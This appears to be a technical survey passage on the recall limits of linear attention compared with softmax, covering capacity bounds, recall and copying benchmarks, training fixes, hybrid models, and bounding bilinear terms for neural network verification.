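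The rank of $A$ also limits approximate recall. When the weights are non-negative and the head divides by the normalizer, each row of $A$ sums to 1, so no eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value. At most $C$ eigenvalues are nonzero, so their sum is at most $C$. This sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries of $A$, which are the weights on the right items, so the average weight on the right item is at most $C/n$. With 100 features and 1,000 items, that is 10%, whatever features the network learns. Sorting the items into $C$ bins, with one feature per bin, reaches this limit, and each read then returns the average of a bin.

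McDermott and colleagues apply a related argument to linear attention meant to imitate softmax. Take the matrix of exponentials $\exp(x_i\cdot x_j)$ for a set of input vectors, with singular values $\sigma_1\geq\sigma_2\geq\dots$. Any approximation with $C$ features has a total squared error of at least $\sum_{i>C}\sigma_i^2$. A few features would be enough if the singular values fell quickly, but in their simulations with Gaussian vectors they fell slowly, and the error grew with both the number of vectors and their dimension. Heads in the models they used have 64 or 128 dimensions, and linear attention usually gets about twice that many features. The bound matters only for imitating softmax, and a network trained with linear attention from the start doesn't have to reproduce softmax weights.

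The limit of one item per feature also applies only to exact values. Often the output only has to be closer to the right item than to any other on a fixed list, such as a vocabulary. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved how many pairs a $d\times d$ matrix can hold under this weaker requirement when the keys and targets are independent Gaussian vectors. The threshold is

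$$d^2\approx 2\,n\log n .$$

The right item scores about 1, while each competitor's score scatters around 0 by about $\sqrt n/d$. The largest of $n$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ times that, and the threshold is where it reaches 1, at $d^2\approx 2n\log n$. For $d=100$ this gives about 755 items, far more than 100, but only for the best possible matrix. The plain sum of products that linear attention stores needs $d^2$ above $8\,n\log n$ to get every item right, which allows about 230. Both formulas are exact only in the limit of large $d$. Lindqvist and Orvieto likewise found in trained models that the number of recalled pairs grows with the total size of the state, and that accuracy declines smoothly with more pairs, as one would expect from interference.

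### One hundred random keys

The Gaussian keys in that theorem have coordinates of both signs, so their overlaps are as often negative as positive. ReLU features have no negative coordinates, so their overlaps are never negative, and this makes a large difference.

Take 100 keys of 100 coordinates each, all independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and let the query equal one of them. For two independent coordinates $u$ and $v$,

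$$\mathbb E\big[\text{ReLU}(u)\,\text{ReLU}(v)\big]=\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\Big)^2=\frac{1}{2\pi},\qquad \mathbb E\big[\text{ReLU}(u)^2\big]=\frac12 .$$

An unrelated key therefore gets on average $\frac{1}{2\pi}\big/\frac12=1/\pi\approx 0.32$ of the weight of the right key. This ratio is also the average cosine between the two feature vectors, whereas the cosine between the raw keys is close to 0. The right key's share of the total is

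$$\frac{1}{1+99/\pi}\approx 3.1\%.$$

With the usual scaling, the right key has a score of about $100/\sqrt{100}=10$ and the others have scores around 0. If the gap were exactly 10, softmax would give the right key $1/(1+99e^{-10})=99.6\%$ of the weight. The other scores actually scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, which lowers this to about 99.3%.

The same calculation works for other feature maps:

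| Feature map | Weight of an unrelated key, relative to the right one | Right key's share among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ELU+1 | 0.685 | 1.5% |
| ReLU | 0.318 | 3.1% |
| ReLU after subtracting 2 from each coordinate | 0.012 | 45% |
| Squared inner product | 0.010 | 50% |
| Softmax | 0.00007 | 99.3% |

The numbers apply when the query matches a stored key exactly, the keys are random, and enough features are active for sums to stay near their averages. Trained keys aren't random, and a network can learn to separate them. With 100 features and 100 items, the $C/n$ limit even allows perfect recall. The 3% is the starting point for ReLU features with random keys, and training has to improve on it.

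The third row shows one way to do that, and a learned ReLU map can find it because its bias $b$ can act as a threshold. But only one coordinate in 44 exceeds 2, so with 100 features about one query in ten has no active features, and its normalizer is zero. Most of the remaining queries have only a few active features, so the 45% holds only for much wider maps. A threshold that improves recall therefore also makes the division by the normalizer harder to verify.

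### Interference that cannot cancel

The overlap between unrelated keys averages $1/\pi$, so each stored value contributes about a third of its full strength to every read. Every answer therefore contains nearly the same background, the sum of all stored values. In the example, this background is about three times as long as the wanted value if the values are vectors of equal length in random directions. With raw, signed keys, the contributions have random signs and largely cancel.

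More features don't remove the background. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, separate the two sources of interference. For $n$ stored items, $C$ random features and values in random directions, they estimate the cosine between the returned vector and the stored value as $1/\sqrt{1+I}$, where $I$ measures the interference:

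$$I=\frac{n-1}{C}+\sum_{j\neq i}\rho_{ij}^2 .$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap that two keys would have with infinitely many features. The first term comes from accidental overlap and shrinks as $C$ grows, but the second stays.

The formula was derived for random Fourier features, but the noise in random ReLU features is nearly the same size. With $\rho_{ij}=1/\pi$ and 100 items, the formula gives a cosine of 0.29 for 100 features and 0.30 for infinitely many. If the keys overlapped only by chance, the cosine would be 0.71 for 100 features and 0.95 for 1,000. Subtracting the average from each ReLU feature would achieve this, because the features of unrelated keys would then have no overlap on average. But some weights would be negative, and the normalizer could pass through zero.

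Qin and colleagues observed the background as attention spread over the whole sequence, which they call attention dilution. For each token, they added up the weights on its nearest neighbours, for neighbourhoods of increasing size. If the nearest 40% of tokens receive 60% of the weight, for instance, attention is somewhat local. The total rose steeply with neighbourhood size in softmax models, but more gradually in models with ELU+1 features, which put much of the weight on distant tokens. That fits the table above, where ELU+1 gives the right key only slightly more than the 1% it would get from uniform weights.

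They also replaced some linear layers in a small language model with softmax layers. Perplexity fell from 4.98 to 3.76 when they replaced the early layers and to 3.90 when they replaced the later ones. They take this as evidence that early layers need to focus on nearby text. But softmax layers improve both focus and recall, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### How well keys can avoid each other

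A network can reduce interference by learning keys that overlap little, which raises the question of how little is possible. Ghriss and Chakraborty treat it as a packing problem: place $T$ unit vectors in $p$ dimensions so that the largest cosine between any two, ignoring sign, is as small as possible. Up to $T=p$ the answer is 0. Beyond that, the Welch bound, a result from 1974, says that the largest squared cosine is at least

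$$\epsilon^\ast=\frac{T-p}{p\,(T-1)}.$$

They then ask which kinds of feature vectors guarantee non-negative weights, and compare three:

- **Vectors without negative coordinates**, such as ReLU and ELU+1 features. Up to $C$ of them can be orthogonal, and the Welch bound applies after that.
- **Vectors with their own length as an extra coordinate.** For unit-length keys the weight is proportional to $1+\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between query and key, so an unrelated key gets half the weight of the right one. Getting this down to a quarter would require keys that point away from each other, and at most three can do so.
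- **Matrices of the form $uu^\top$**, for which the weight is the squared inner product. Squaring makes small cosines much smaller.

To turn overlap into capacity, they compare the strength of the wanted value with the combined strength of the interference, and count an item as retrievable when the ratio exceeds 1. If all the unwanted keys sit exactly at the Welch bound and the values point in random directions, the ratios are

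$$\underbrace{\frac{p}{T-p}}_{\text{raw inner product}}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{p^2(T-1)}{(T-p)^2}}_{\text{squared inner product}}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{e^{2(1-\sqrt{\epsilon^\ast})/\tau}}{T-1}}_{\text{softmax}}$$

where $1/\tau$ is the factor by which softmax multiplies the cosines before taking exponentials. For $p=100$ the raw inner product stays above 1 up to 200 items and the squared one up to about 10,200. With the factor of 10 from the random-key example, softmax manages about 66 million.

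These are upper limits, since such perfect arrangements of keys usually don't exist and a ratio of 1 is a lenient standard. Trained models also don't use all of their capacity. A variant with about half the state recalled the hardest items better than the full version, and Ghriss and Chakraborty conclude that its keys were easier to learn.

Squaring increases capacity only by enlarging the state, without adding parameters to the network. The matrix $uu^\top$ has 5,050 distinct entries for $p=100$, and the head stores about two items per feature, the same as with the raw inner product. Softmax doesn't need to enlarge a state this way because it keeps every key instead of using a fixed-size state.

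### Larger feature maps and the delta rule

A larger feature map raises the cap, but only if it separates the keys that actually occur. Schlag and colleagues designed such a map from products of ReLUs. In two dimensions, its four features are $\text{ReLU}(\pm x_1)\,\text{ReLU}(\pm x_2)$, one for each combination of signs, so exactly one feature is active in each quadrant and keys from different quadrants never interfere. In a toy recall task with 64-dimensional keys, ELU+1 features began to make errors at about 60 items. The new map, tested with 128, 256 and 384 features, began to make errors when the number of items was close to the number of features, as the capacity argument predicts.

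On the small head, the map can't distinguish $k_1$ from $k_2$. They lie in the same quadrant, and each has the same single active feature, $1\cdot 0.2=0.2$. Reading with either key therefore returns 0, the average of 1 and −1. Training would have to move the keys into different quadrants before the head could distinguish them. The map also adds a product of two ReLUs to every feature that a verifier must handle, whereas widening a learned ReLU map keeps the features piecewise linear.

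When an additive state receives two values under the same key, it holds their sum, and no query can recover which came later. The delta rule instead overwrites the old value.

The delta rule's correction for a new item still changes the answers for older items with different but overlapping keys. In the small head, the delta rule brought the value under $k_2$ closer to its target than the additive state did, but the value under $k_1$ fell from 0.64 to 0.48 (the target is 1).

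The state $(1.25,-1.25)$ returns exactly the right values for both items, 1 for $k_1$ and −1 for $k_2$, although the keys aren't orthogonal. If the update rule can produce any state, exact recall requires only linearly independent key features. But a $C$-dimensional feature space has at most $C$ linearly independent vectors, so a better update rule uses the state's capacity more fully without raising the cap. Pandey and Singh (2026) base the update in *Variational Linear Attention* on least-squares fitting, and they note that it has the same cap per head as linear attention and DeltaNet.

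### When softmax behaves linearly

The contrast with softmax depends on the scores being large. Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, study prompts whose tokens are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and covariance $\Gamma$. As the prompt grows without limit, the softmax output for a query token $z$ approaches

$$Vm+V\,\Gamma K^\top Q\,z,$$

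where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. This is a linear function of $z$ plus a constant.

Softmax and linear attention can give the same output, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let the tokens $x$ be standard normal numbers that serve as their own keys and values, and let the query be $q$. Softmax attention weights each token by $e^{qx}$, which shifts the bell curve of tokens by $q$, so the weighted average is $q$. Unnormalized linear attention, divided by the number of tokens, computes the average of $(qx)\,x$, which is also $q$. The two agree because the output is an average over very many tokens, so no single token matters.

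How long the prompt must be to get close to the limit depends on the scores. Boursier and Boyer prove that the expected squared difference from the limit shrinks at least as fast as $\log L/L^{c}$ for a prompt of $L$ tokens, where the exponent $c$ depends on the attention weights and gets smaller as the tokens spread out more. In the one-dimensional example with $q=5$, the limit is 5, but a prompt of 1,000 tokens typically contains nothing above about 3.2, and softmax can't return more than the largest token in the prompt.

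Long prompts also weaken softmax recall if the scores stay the same. In the random-key example, the right key has a weight of $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$ before normalization, and each unrelated key averages 1.65. About 13,000 unrelated keys together match the right key's weight, and among a million unrelated keys, the right key's share is 1.3%. With ReLU features, about three unrelated keys are enough to match the right key's weight. To keep recalling single items, softmax needs scores that grow with the logarithm of the number of items, as Ghriss and Chakraborty also derive, and a network can learn larger scores.

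A verifier can't replace softmax with its linear limit. The theorem describes an average over random prompts, but a verified bound has to hold for every input in the box, including those where one key gets most of the attention weight.

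## Testing recall and long-context retrieval

Interference limits what a fixed-size state can return, but the usual measures of a language model barely reflect it. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained five models of about 340 million parameters that differ only in their attention. The model with Kimi Delta Attention predicted Wikipedia text slightly better than the one with softmax (perplexity 25.9 against 26.2). But it scored 12.6% at extracting a stated fact from a document about a medical device, typically around 2,300 tokens long, while the softmax model scored 50.5%. Anyone who replaces softmax therefore has to test recall separately.

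### Recall, copying and needles

In the standard synthetic test, multi-query associative recall, the model reads a list of key-value pairs, then a series of keys, and must answer each key with its value. In an example from Arora and colleagues, a model that has read A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 should answer the queries A, C, F, E, B with 4, 6, 1, 2, 3. Every sequence pairs keys and values randomly, so memorizing pairs during training doesn't help.

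*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test because earlier versions were misleadingly easy. They had one question per sequence, always at the same position, and fewer than 50 different tokens. Gated convolutions, a family of efficient models without attention, solved them perfectly but still predicted real text worse than softmax models did. To locate the difference, the researchers picked out the tokens that a model could have recalled from earlier in the text, such as "Rice" in the second mention of "Tim Rice", and excluded common phrases that a model could have learned in training. These were only 6.4% of tokens but accounted for 82% of the gap in prediction on average. A softmax model with 70 million parameters predicted them better than a gated convolution with 1.4 billion.

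Copying is a harsher test. The model reads a random string and must write it out again. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove by counting that a fixed state must eventually fail. Once the string has ended, everything the model writes depends on its state alone. A state of $B$ bits has $2^B$ possible values and so can lead to at most $2^B$ different outputs, but there are $D^L$ strings of length $L$ over an alphabet of $D$ symbols. If

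$$B<L\log_2 D-1,$$

the model gets more than half of all strings wrong.

By this limit, a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, but in experiments, recall failed on much shorter strings. Jelassi and colleagues compared transformers with Mamba, a recurrent model whose fixed-size state works much like that of gated linear attention, at about 160 million parameters each. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. When the models were trained on strings of at most 50 letters and tested on longer ones, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually.

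They also tested whether pretrained models could retrieve a number from a phone book in the prompt. Pythia transformers did much better than Mamba models of similar size, although the Mamba models had lower perplexity on ordinary text.

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a model reads a long stretch of filler with one item, the needle, hidden in it and must then retrieve that item. The type of needle makes a large difference. A model may find a word reliably and fail on a UUID, a 128-bit identifier in which one incorrect character makes the whole answer wrong. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the task labels are inconsistent. In the first single-needle task of RULER, a common benchmark, the needle is a word according to Ghriss and Chakraborty and a number according to Lindqvist and Orvieto.

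### Where the recall gap appears

Lindqvist and Orvieto's November 2026 study is the most thorough comparison of current designs. It covers softmax attention, gated linear attention, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. The researchers trained each model on 15 billion tokens of educational web text with a context of 4,096 tokens, and each linear layer had a state of 131,072 numbers.

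They first applied the *Zoology* method to text the models had not seen. Only 1.7% of its tokens counted as recallable, partly because the corpus and tokenizer were different. On those tokens, the linear models had a loss 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than softmax. (The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, so 0.69 nats more means half the probability.) On all other tokens, the difference was between −0.02 and +0.04 nats.

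Next they separated two ways in which a rare word can return. It may follow the same token as at its first mention, or a different one. For words first mentioned at least 512 tokens earlier, the loss of the linear models exceeded that of softmax by:

- 0.02 to 0.20 nats after a different token;
- 0.52 to 0.85 nats after the same token.

In the second case, softmax typically gave the right word about 1.7 to 2.3 times as much probability. Its advantage is greatest in prefix matching, where the model finds where the preceding words appeared earlier and repeats what came next. This requires picking one position out of thousands, and linear attention spreads its weight too widely to do that. Jelassi and colleagues use prefix matching in their proof that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings.

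Prompts matter for the same reason. In several question-answering tasks, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the correct answer in the supporting document with random words, so that a model could only give the new answer by reading it there. With the ordinary question, softmax reproduced the planted answer in 16.4% of cases on one trivia dataset, and Kimi Delta Attention did so in 14.4%. When the prompt instead ended with the four words that preceded the answer in the document, the figures rose to 73.8% and 60.3%, and the gap widened from 2 to 13.5 percentage points. A fair test of recall should therefore include a prompt that repeats the document's exact wording.

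### Architecture or training

Poor recall could mean that the state is too small, or that the network never learned to use it during training. Lindqvist and Orvieto tried to distinguish these explanations by training single layers directly on recall.

With a state of $S$ numbers and 8,192 different tokens, the layers recalled about $S/32$ pairs. The ratio hardly changed when they varied the number of parameters or the shape of the state while keeping $S$ fixed. With 32,768 different tokens it was about $S/36$, or about 3,600 pairs for a layer of the size used in their language models. They trained layers of that size on 4,096 pairs in a context of about 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 pairs and plain linear attention recalled 3,018. Both counts exceed the 1,024 key features in each layer, but the limit of one item per feature applies only when values must be retrieved exactly.

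The layers copied random tokens at a similar rate, about $S/30$, so each recalled token takes up about 30 numbers in the state. One token from this vocabulary needs only 15 bits by the counting argument, which is less than a single number holds in most formats. Interference therefore limits recall in practice, long before the state runs out of bits.

Designs with the same state size still differed when the string was long:

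| Attention | Tokens copied correctly, out of 4,096 |
|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | 3,743 |
| DeltaNet | 3,701 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 3,605 |
| Gated linear attention, one decay factor per head | 3,428 |
| Gated linear attention, one decay factor per row | 2,738 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 1,988 |

Kimi Delta Attention, the strongest linear model on language, came last, largely because of its separate decay factors. In 43.7% of the rows, the stored content lost more than half its strength with every token, so those rows retained almost nothing. The single factor per head in Gated DeltaNet stayed so close to 1 that it had no effect. Since both designs can set their decay to 1, the loss comes from what the gates learned.

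In the decisive experiment, which used whole language models, Lindqvist and Orvieto gave a pretrained DeltaNet and the pretrained softmax model the same passage twice in a row and counted how many tokens of the repetition each predicted correctly. At every step the model received the correct preceding tokens (teacher forcing). This makes the task easier, because one mistake doesn't affect the later predictions and a model that had never seen the passage could still guess some of the words.

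With a passage of 2,048 tokens, softmax got 95.4% right and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens DeltaNet was down to about 50%, which is what it achieved without having seen the passage at all. (Softmax also dropped, to 33%, because the copy now ran past the length it had trained on.)

Further training on copying alone brought DeltaNet to 99.8% accuracy at 4,096 tokens and the softmax model to 100%. On longer passages, the softmax model fell to 3% at 8,192 tokens, while DeltaNet still reached 62% at 16,384. More training on passages of up to 16,384 tokens raised DeltaNet to 98% at that length. Its architecture and state size stayed the same throughout, so the pretrained DeltaNet had room for the passage but had not learned to use that room.

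The training lowered DeltaNet's accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.4% to 22.4% on text without a repeated passage. The network can copy but has lost much of its language ability, so it proves what the state can hold but is not a usable model.

Training only partly explains this result. The softmax model was trained on the same 15 billion tokens and learned to copy, while DeltaNet didn't, so the architecture affects what a model learns from ordinary training. Lindqvist and Orvieto suspect two biases, towards recent tokens and towards spreading attention widely. The state also limits how many tokens the model can store, though the lengths tested here are well below that limit. If all 20 layers stored different tokens, at one token per 30 numbers, the model could hold about 87,000 tokens. A softmax model is limited only by memory. The copying experiment covers only one linear design,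 at a size far below that of current commercial models.

### Training for recall

Copying alone spoils the language model, so Lindqvist and Orvieto looked for milder changes that strengthen recall within ordinary training. They settled on two.

The first repeats sentences. Passages of about 64 tokens reappear later in the same context, and the copies make up about 10% of the text. The second gives more weight to tokens for which distant context helps. An additional pass computes the probability of each token from a window of at most 512 tokens. Let $\Delta$ be the logarithm of the probability with the full context minus the logarithm of the probability with the short one. Then the weight of the token in the training loss is

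$$w=\min(e^{\Delta},5)\quad\text{if }\Delta>1,\qquad w=1\quad\text{otherwise},$$

and tokens in the first 128 positions of a window always have weight 1. If the full context raises the probability of a token from 0.1 to 0.4, for example, then $\Delta=1.39$ and the token counts four times.

Kimi Delta Attention extracted facts from documents with 21.0% accuracy. Applying both changes during the last fifth of training raised this to 39.1%, and applying them from the start raised it to 48.9%, close to the 52.1% of the softmax model with standard training. Mean perplexity on two language benchmarks rose by about 2, from 27.8.

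The comparison favors linear attention too much, because softmax benefits from the same changes. With both changes applied in the last fifth of training, softmax's extraction accuracy rose to 65.4%. Its loss on recallable tokens at least 512 tokens away also fell, by 0.37 nats. With the changes, all four linear models had a lower loss on these tokens than softmax with standard training. Compared with softmax trained the same way, though, the gap narrowed by only about a third, for example from 0.33 to 0.22 nats for Kimi Delta Attention.

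Needle tests gave less stable results. The Kimi Delta Attention model trained with both changes from the start found 99% of the needles in one task at 2,000 tokens, 40% at 4,000 and 97% at 8,000. With teacher forcing, it scored 100%, 95% and 100% on the same tests. It usually predicted the next token correctly when given the correct preceding tokens, but often failed to generate the whole answer by itself. A model that succeeds at the longest length can therefore still fail at shorter ones, and a test with teacher forcing can't replace one in which the model generates the answer.

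This repair changes the network's weights but not its operations, which is a big advantage for verification because the verifier has no new operations to bound.

### Larger states and better updates

Ghriss and Chakraborty tested how much the larger state of the squared inner product helps recall. They trained small models on sequences of 256 tokens with at most 64 pairs, then tested them on sequences up to 16 times as long, with up to 1,024 pairs. The "in halves" version splits each query and key into two halves and adds the squared inner products of the halves, which cuts the state by half.

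| Attention | Numbers stored | Accuracy at 1,024 tokens | Accuracy at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1,048,576 (at 4,096 tokens) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 8,192 | 0.944 | 0.170 |
| Gated DeltaNet, wider heads | 65,536 | 1.000 | 0.419 |
| Squared inner product, in halves | 135,168 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| Squared inner product | 266,240 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| Squared inner product with delta rule | 266,240 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

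State size is only part of the explanation. Another variant, which compresses the squared features into 67,584 numbers, reached an accuracy of 0.958 at 4,096 tokens, more than twice that of Gated DeltaNet, which uses nearly the same amount of memory. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that state size mattered far more than anything else, but they trained and tested each layer on the same number of pairs. Extrapolating to longer sequences seems to depend more on the features.

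A verifier would prefer feature maps with no negative coordinates, such as ReLU and ELU+1. In this study, accuracy with these maps collapsed once the number of pairs went just past the head dimension.

The gains carried over to language models of 340 million parameters, though less completely. On the UUID needle, with contexts of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, softmax retrieved 95.6% and 93.0%. The squared inner product in halves retrieved 91.0% and 61.6%, and the full squared version only 75.8% and 45.8%. Gated DeltaNet retrieved 0.4% at both lengths, although it retrieved words well. The models were trained on contexts of 2,048 tokens, so the longer test was close to their training length.

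Ghriss and Chakraborty also tested overwriting. Each key appears twice with different values, and the model must return the later one. Purely additive attention with the squared features scored about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between the two values, and so did softmax without positional information. Adding the delta rule to the squared features raised the average to 99.9%. A model that has to follow changing facts needs this test as well as the recall test, because a perfect score on one is little evidence of a good score on the other.

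Weak baselines can also make an update rule look more powerful than it is. Pandey and Singh tested their Variational Linear Attention with four heads, each with a 32-by-32 state, on up to 24 pairs. It recalled all of them, while DeltaNet scored 1% and plain linear attention 7.4%. With 8 pairs, it also kept its perfect score when they lengthened the sequence from 64 to 512 tokens. But their softmax baseline scored only 7 to 8% with 24 pairs, although softmax solves this task in the other studies. By the $S/32$ rule, a state of 4,096 numbers should also let plain linear attention recall about 128 pairs. The baselines had evidently not learned the task, perhaps because training was short or because their layers had no convolution to connect each value with the key before it. The experiment supports the claim that the new update learns recall faster under these conditions, but it can't establish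 that its capacity is higher. With 48 pairs, the new method itself scored only 4.4%.

A useful check on any such result is whether softmax solves the task in the same set-up.

### Bringing back some softmax

The most reliable fix is to keep softmax attention for some of the computation. In 2023, Arora and colleagues added attention to gated convolutions only at repeated word pairs and in fewer than 10% of the layers. This outperformed the transformer baseline on their text collection, and the best version of the idea closed 97.4% of the gap. The work was a proof of concept, because the rule for finding repeated pairs was built into the design.

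A sliding window is simpler. In 2024, Arora and colleagues combined the Taylor feature map, applied to the whole text, with softmax over the most recent 64 tokens. In their synthetic test, the combination recovered 90.8% of the recall accuracy of full softmax. Neither part worked well alone, because linear attention was too imprecise to compare neighbouring tokens and the window excluded earlier text. Recall over long documents remained hard. At 1.3 billion parameters, the combination scored 24.4% on the medical-device documents, against 12.9% for Mamba and 73.2% for the transformer.

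A softmax window helps a model recall only the tokens still inside it. McDermott and colleagues started from a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 whose attention had been converted to a 64-token softmax window plus linear attention. With a 4,000-token context, this model found the simplest needle in 0.6% of cases. Widening the window to 512 tokens raised this to 8.8%.

Their method, LoLA, splits the same budget between a window of 256 tokens and a cache of 256 older key-value pairs that the state retrieves poorly. It adds all other pairs to the state. With the same weights, LoLA raised accuracy to 97.4%, and its memory was 4.6 times smaller than the original Llama's.

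LoLA's performance depends on which pairs it caches. In a test at 512 tokens with a 64-token window and 64 cached pairs, LoLA's criterion scored 99%. Caching the pairs whose linear weight differed most from the softmax weight scored 11.4%, less than doubling the window (29.4%). This suggests that the linear part shouldn't aim to imitate softmax closely, and that it matters more which items the state can't hold.

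On ten harder tasks from the same benchmark, which involve finding several needles, tracking variables, counting words or answering questions, LoLA averaged 45.2% at 4,000 tokens with a larger cache. The original Llama averaged 91.7%.

Large models mostly mix whole layers of softmax and linear attention instead. MiniMax-Text-01, an open-weight model from January 2025, has one softmax layer for every seven layers of linear attention. Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, has one for every three layers of Gated DeltaNet, and Kimi Linear uses the same ratio with Kimi Delta Attention. MiniMax then returned to softmax in every layer with its M2 model in October 2025. Mixing layers gives up part of the benefit of linear attention, since the softmax layers still need quadratic compute and growing memory.

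### What a hybrid does to a proof

All of these hybrids reintroduce the exponential. The exact methods for piecewise linear functions and polynomials cannot handle a network with even one softmax layer. Bound propagation still works, but it needs a relaxation of softmax, which the replacement was meant to remove. If one attention layer in four uses softmax, those layers are as hard to bound as before, and any looseness in their bounds carries into later layers.

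Caching adds a difficulty that plain softmax doesn't have. If $\mathcal C$ is the set of pairs in LoLA's window and cache, each head computes

$$\text{out}=\frac{\phi(q)^\top S+\sum_{i\in\mathcal C}e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k}}\,v_i}{\phi(q)^\top z+\sum_{i\in\mathcal C}e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k}}},$$

where $S$ and $z$ contain only the other pairs. Which pairs belong to $\mathcal C$ depends on the input, so a small change in the input can move a pair from one sum to the other.

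The small head illustrates this. Suppose it may cache one of its two items and caches the one that its two-item state returns less accurately. Reading with $k_1$ gives 0.444 instead of 1, and reading with $k_2$ gives −0.444 instead of −1. The errors are equal, so an arbitrarily small change of a key decides the matter. Leaving out the $\sqrt{d_k}$ as before, the two possible outputs are

$$\frac{e^{1}\cdot 1+0.2\cdot(-1)}{e^{1}+0.2}=0.863\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1\cdot 1+e^{0.2}\cdot(-1)}{1+e^{0.2}}=-0.100,$$

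the first with $k_1$ in the cache and the second with $k_2$. The output jumps from one to the other without passing through the values between them. A verifier has to cover both choices, and with a large cache the number of possible choices could be enormous. The jump is this large because ReLU weights are on a different scale from exponentials. McDermott and colleagues use features that imitate softmax, and if the imitation were perfect, moving an item would change nothing.

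Short inputs also hide the problem. If a text fits into the window, no pair reaches the state, and the head computes ordinary softmax attention. Transformer verifiers are usually tested on short sentences, and verifying such a model on those would amount to verifying a softmax transformer.

How much recall matters depends on the task. A classifier that reads one sentence may need little, and McDermott and colleagues found that more caching made no difference on a short-context reasoning task. For a network that needs both recall and proofs, the options that avoid softmax are training for recall and widening a learned ReLU map. No experiment described here combines the two on such a network.

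## Bounding the products of queries, keys and values

A head with ReLU features leaves a verifier the fewest kinds of operation. For one query, it computes

$$\text{out}=\frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_j=\sum_{m=1}^{C}\phi_m(q)\,\phi_m(k_j).$$

Apart from the division and the ReLUs inside $\phi$, the only nonlinear operations in linear attention are two kinds of bilinear term, meaning products whose factors both vary with the input. One multiplies query features by key features, and the other multiplies weights by values. Softmax attention contains the same two kinds of product, but with the raw coordinates of queries and keys instead of features. The existing methods for bounding these products therefore also work for linear attention, but most of their looseness remains.

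### Four planes around one product

Suppose a verifier already knows that $x$ lies in $[l_x,u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y,u_y]$. Then $x-l_x$ and $y-l_y$ are both non-negative, so their product is too. Multiplying out $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\geq 0$ gives the first of the following inequalities, and the other three pairs of differences give the rest:

$$xy\geq l_y x+l_x y-l_xl_y,\qquad xy\geq u_y x+u_x y-u_xu_y,$$
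$$xy\leq u_y x+l_x y-l_xu_y,\qquad xy\leq l_y x+u_x y-u_xl_y.$$

Together they form the McCormick envelope, which Garth McCormick published in 1976. Each right-hand side is a plane, and no convex relaxation of a single product is tighter. For example, the first lower plane equals $xy$ at three corners of the box, so any convex function that is at most $xy$ at those corners is also at most the plane on the triangle between them. The same argument applies to the second lower plane on the other triangle.

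Let $r_x$ and $r_y$ be half the widths of the two ranges, and let $s$ and $t$ give the position in the box, from −1 at the lower end to 1 at the upper end. The first lower plane falls short of $xy$ by $r_xr_y(1+s)(1+t)$ and the second by $r_xr_y(1-s)(1-t)$. When both planes are used, the error is the smaller of these gaps. It is largest at the centre, where both gaps equal $r_xr_y$, a quarter of the product of the two widths. The error of a single plane can reach the whole product, at the one corner the plane doesn't touch.

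For example, one token $x$ in $[0,1]$ can supply a key feature $x$ and a value $1-x$, with a query feature of 1. The attention head then multiplies $x$ by $1-x$, and the product never exceeds 0.25. A verifier that relaxes the product on its own uses only the fact that both factors lie in $[0,1]$, so its two upper planes reduce to $x$ and $1-x$. Either plane alone gives an upper bound of 1, and the two together give 0.5, reached at $x=0.5$. The remaining error of 0.25 is a quarter of the product of the widths of the factors' intervals.

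The error depends on the product of two widths, so halving the width of the input box cuts it to about a quarter. Splitting helps for the same reason. If branch and bound cuts the range of $x$ at 0.5, the second upper plane becomes the constant 0.25 on the lower half, the first does the same on the upper half, and the bound is exact. This example is favorable because the true maximum falls at a corner of both pieces.

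### From one product to a whole head

Bound propagation carries one linear function per bound, so it can't use both planes at once. Shi and colleagues fix the choice in advance. For the lower bound they always take the first lower plane above, and for the upper bound the first upper plane. A weight or a score is a sum of such products, so its lower bound is the sum of the planes:

$$\sum_m x_m y_m\;\geq\;\sum_m\big(l_{y,m}\,x_m+l_{x,m}\,y_m-l_{x,m}\,l_{y,m}\big).$$

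The right-hand side is linear in the factors, so the verifier can replace each factor with a linear bound in terms of the input, choosing the lower or upper bound by the sign of the factor's coefficient, as it does for ReLUs. It bounds the product of weight and value the same way, except that the sum runs over tokens instead of feature dimensions.

Carrying this backward through attention would take a lot of computation, because each output position depends on every input position. Shi and colleagues therefore compute bounds forward through attention layers, as functions of only the words that may change, and backward through everything else. On a small model for restaurant reviews, the purely backward method certified an average radius of 0.947 in 140 seconds. The mixed method certified 0.946 in 26 seconds, and a purely forward one certified 0.599 in 12 seconds.

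The errors add up across tokens and feature dimensions. If 100 tokens each contribute a product like $x(1-x)$ to an unnormalized output, the true maximum is 25, but the envelope's upper bound is 50. For one query, 100 keys, 64 features and values of length 64, the head multiplies 6,400 pairs of features and 6,400 pairs of weights and values. A learned ReLU map widened to 256 features to improve recall needs 25,600 feature products. Each extra product adds an error unless the wider map also makes the individual features smaller.

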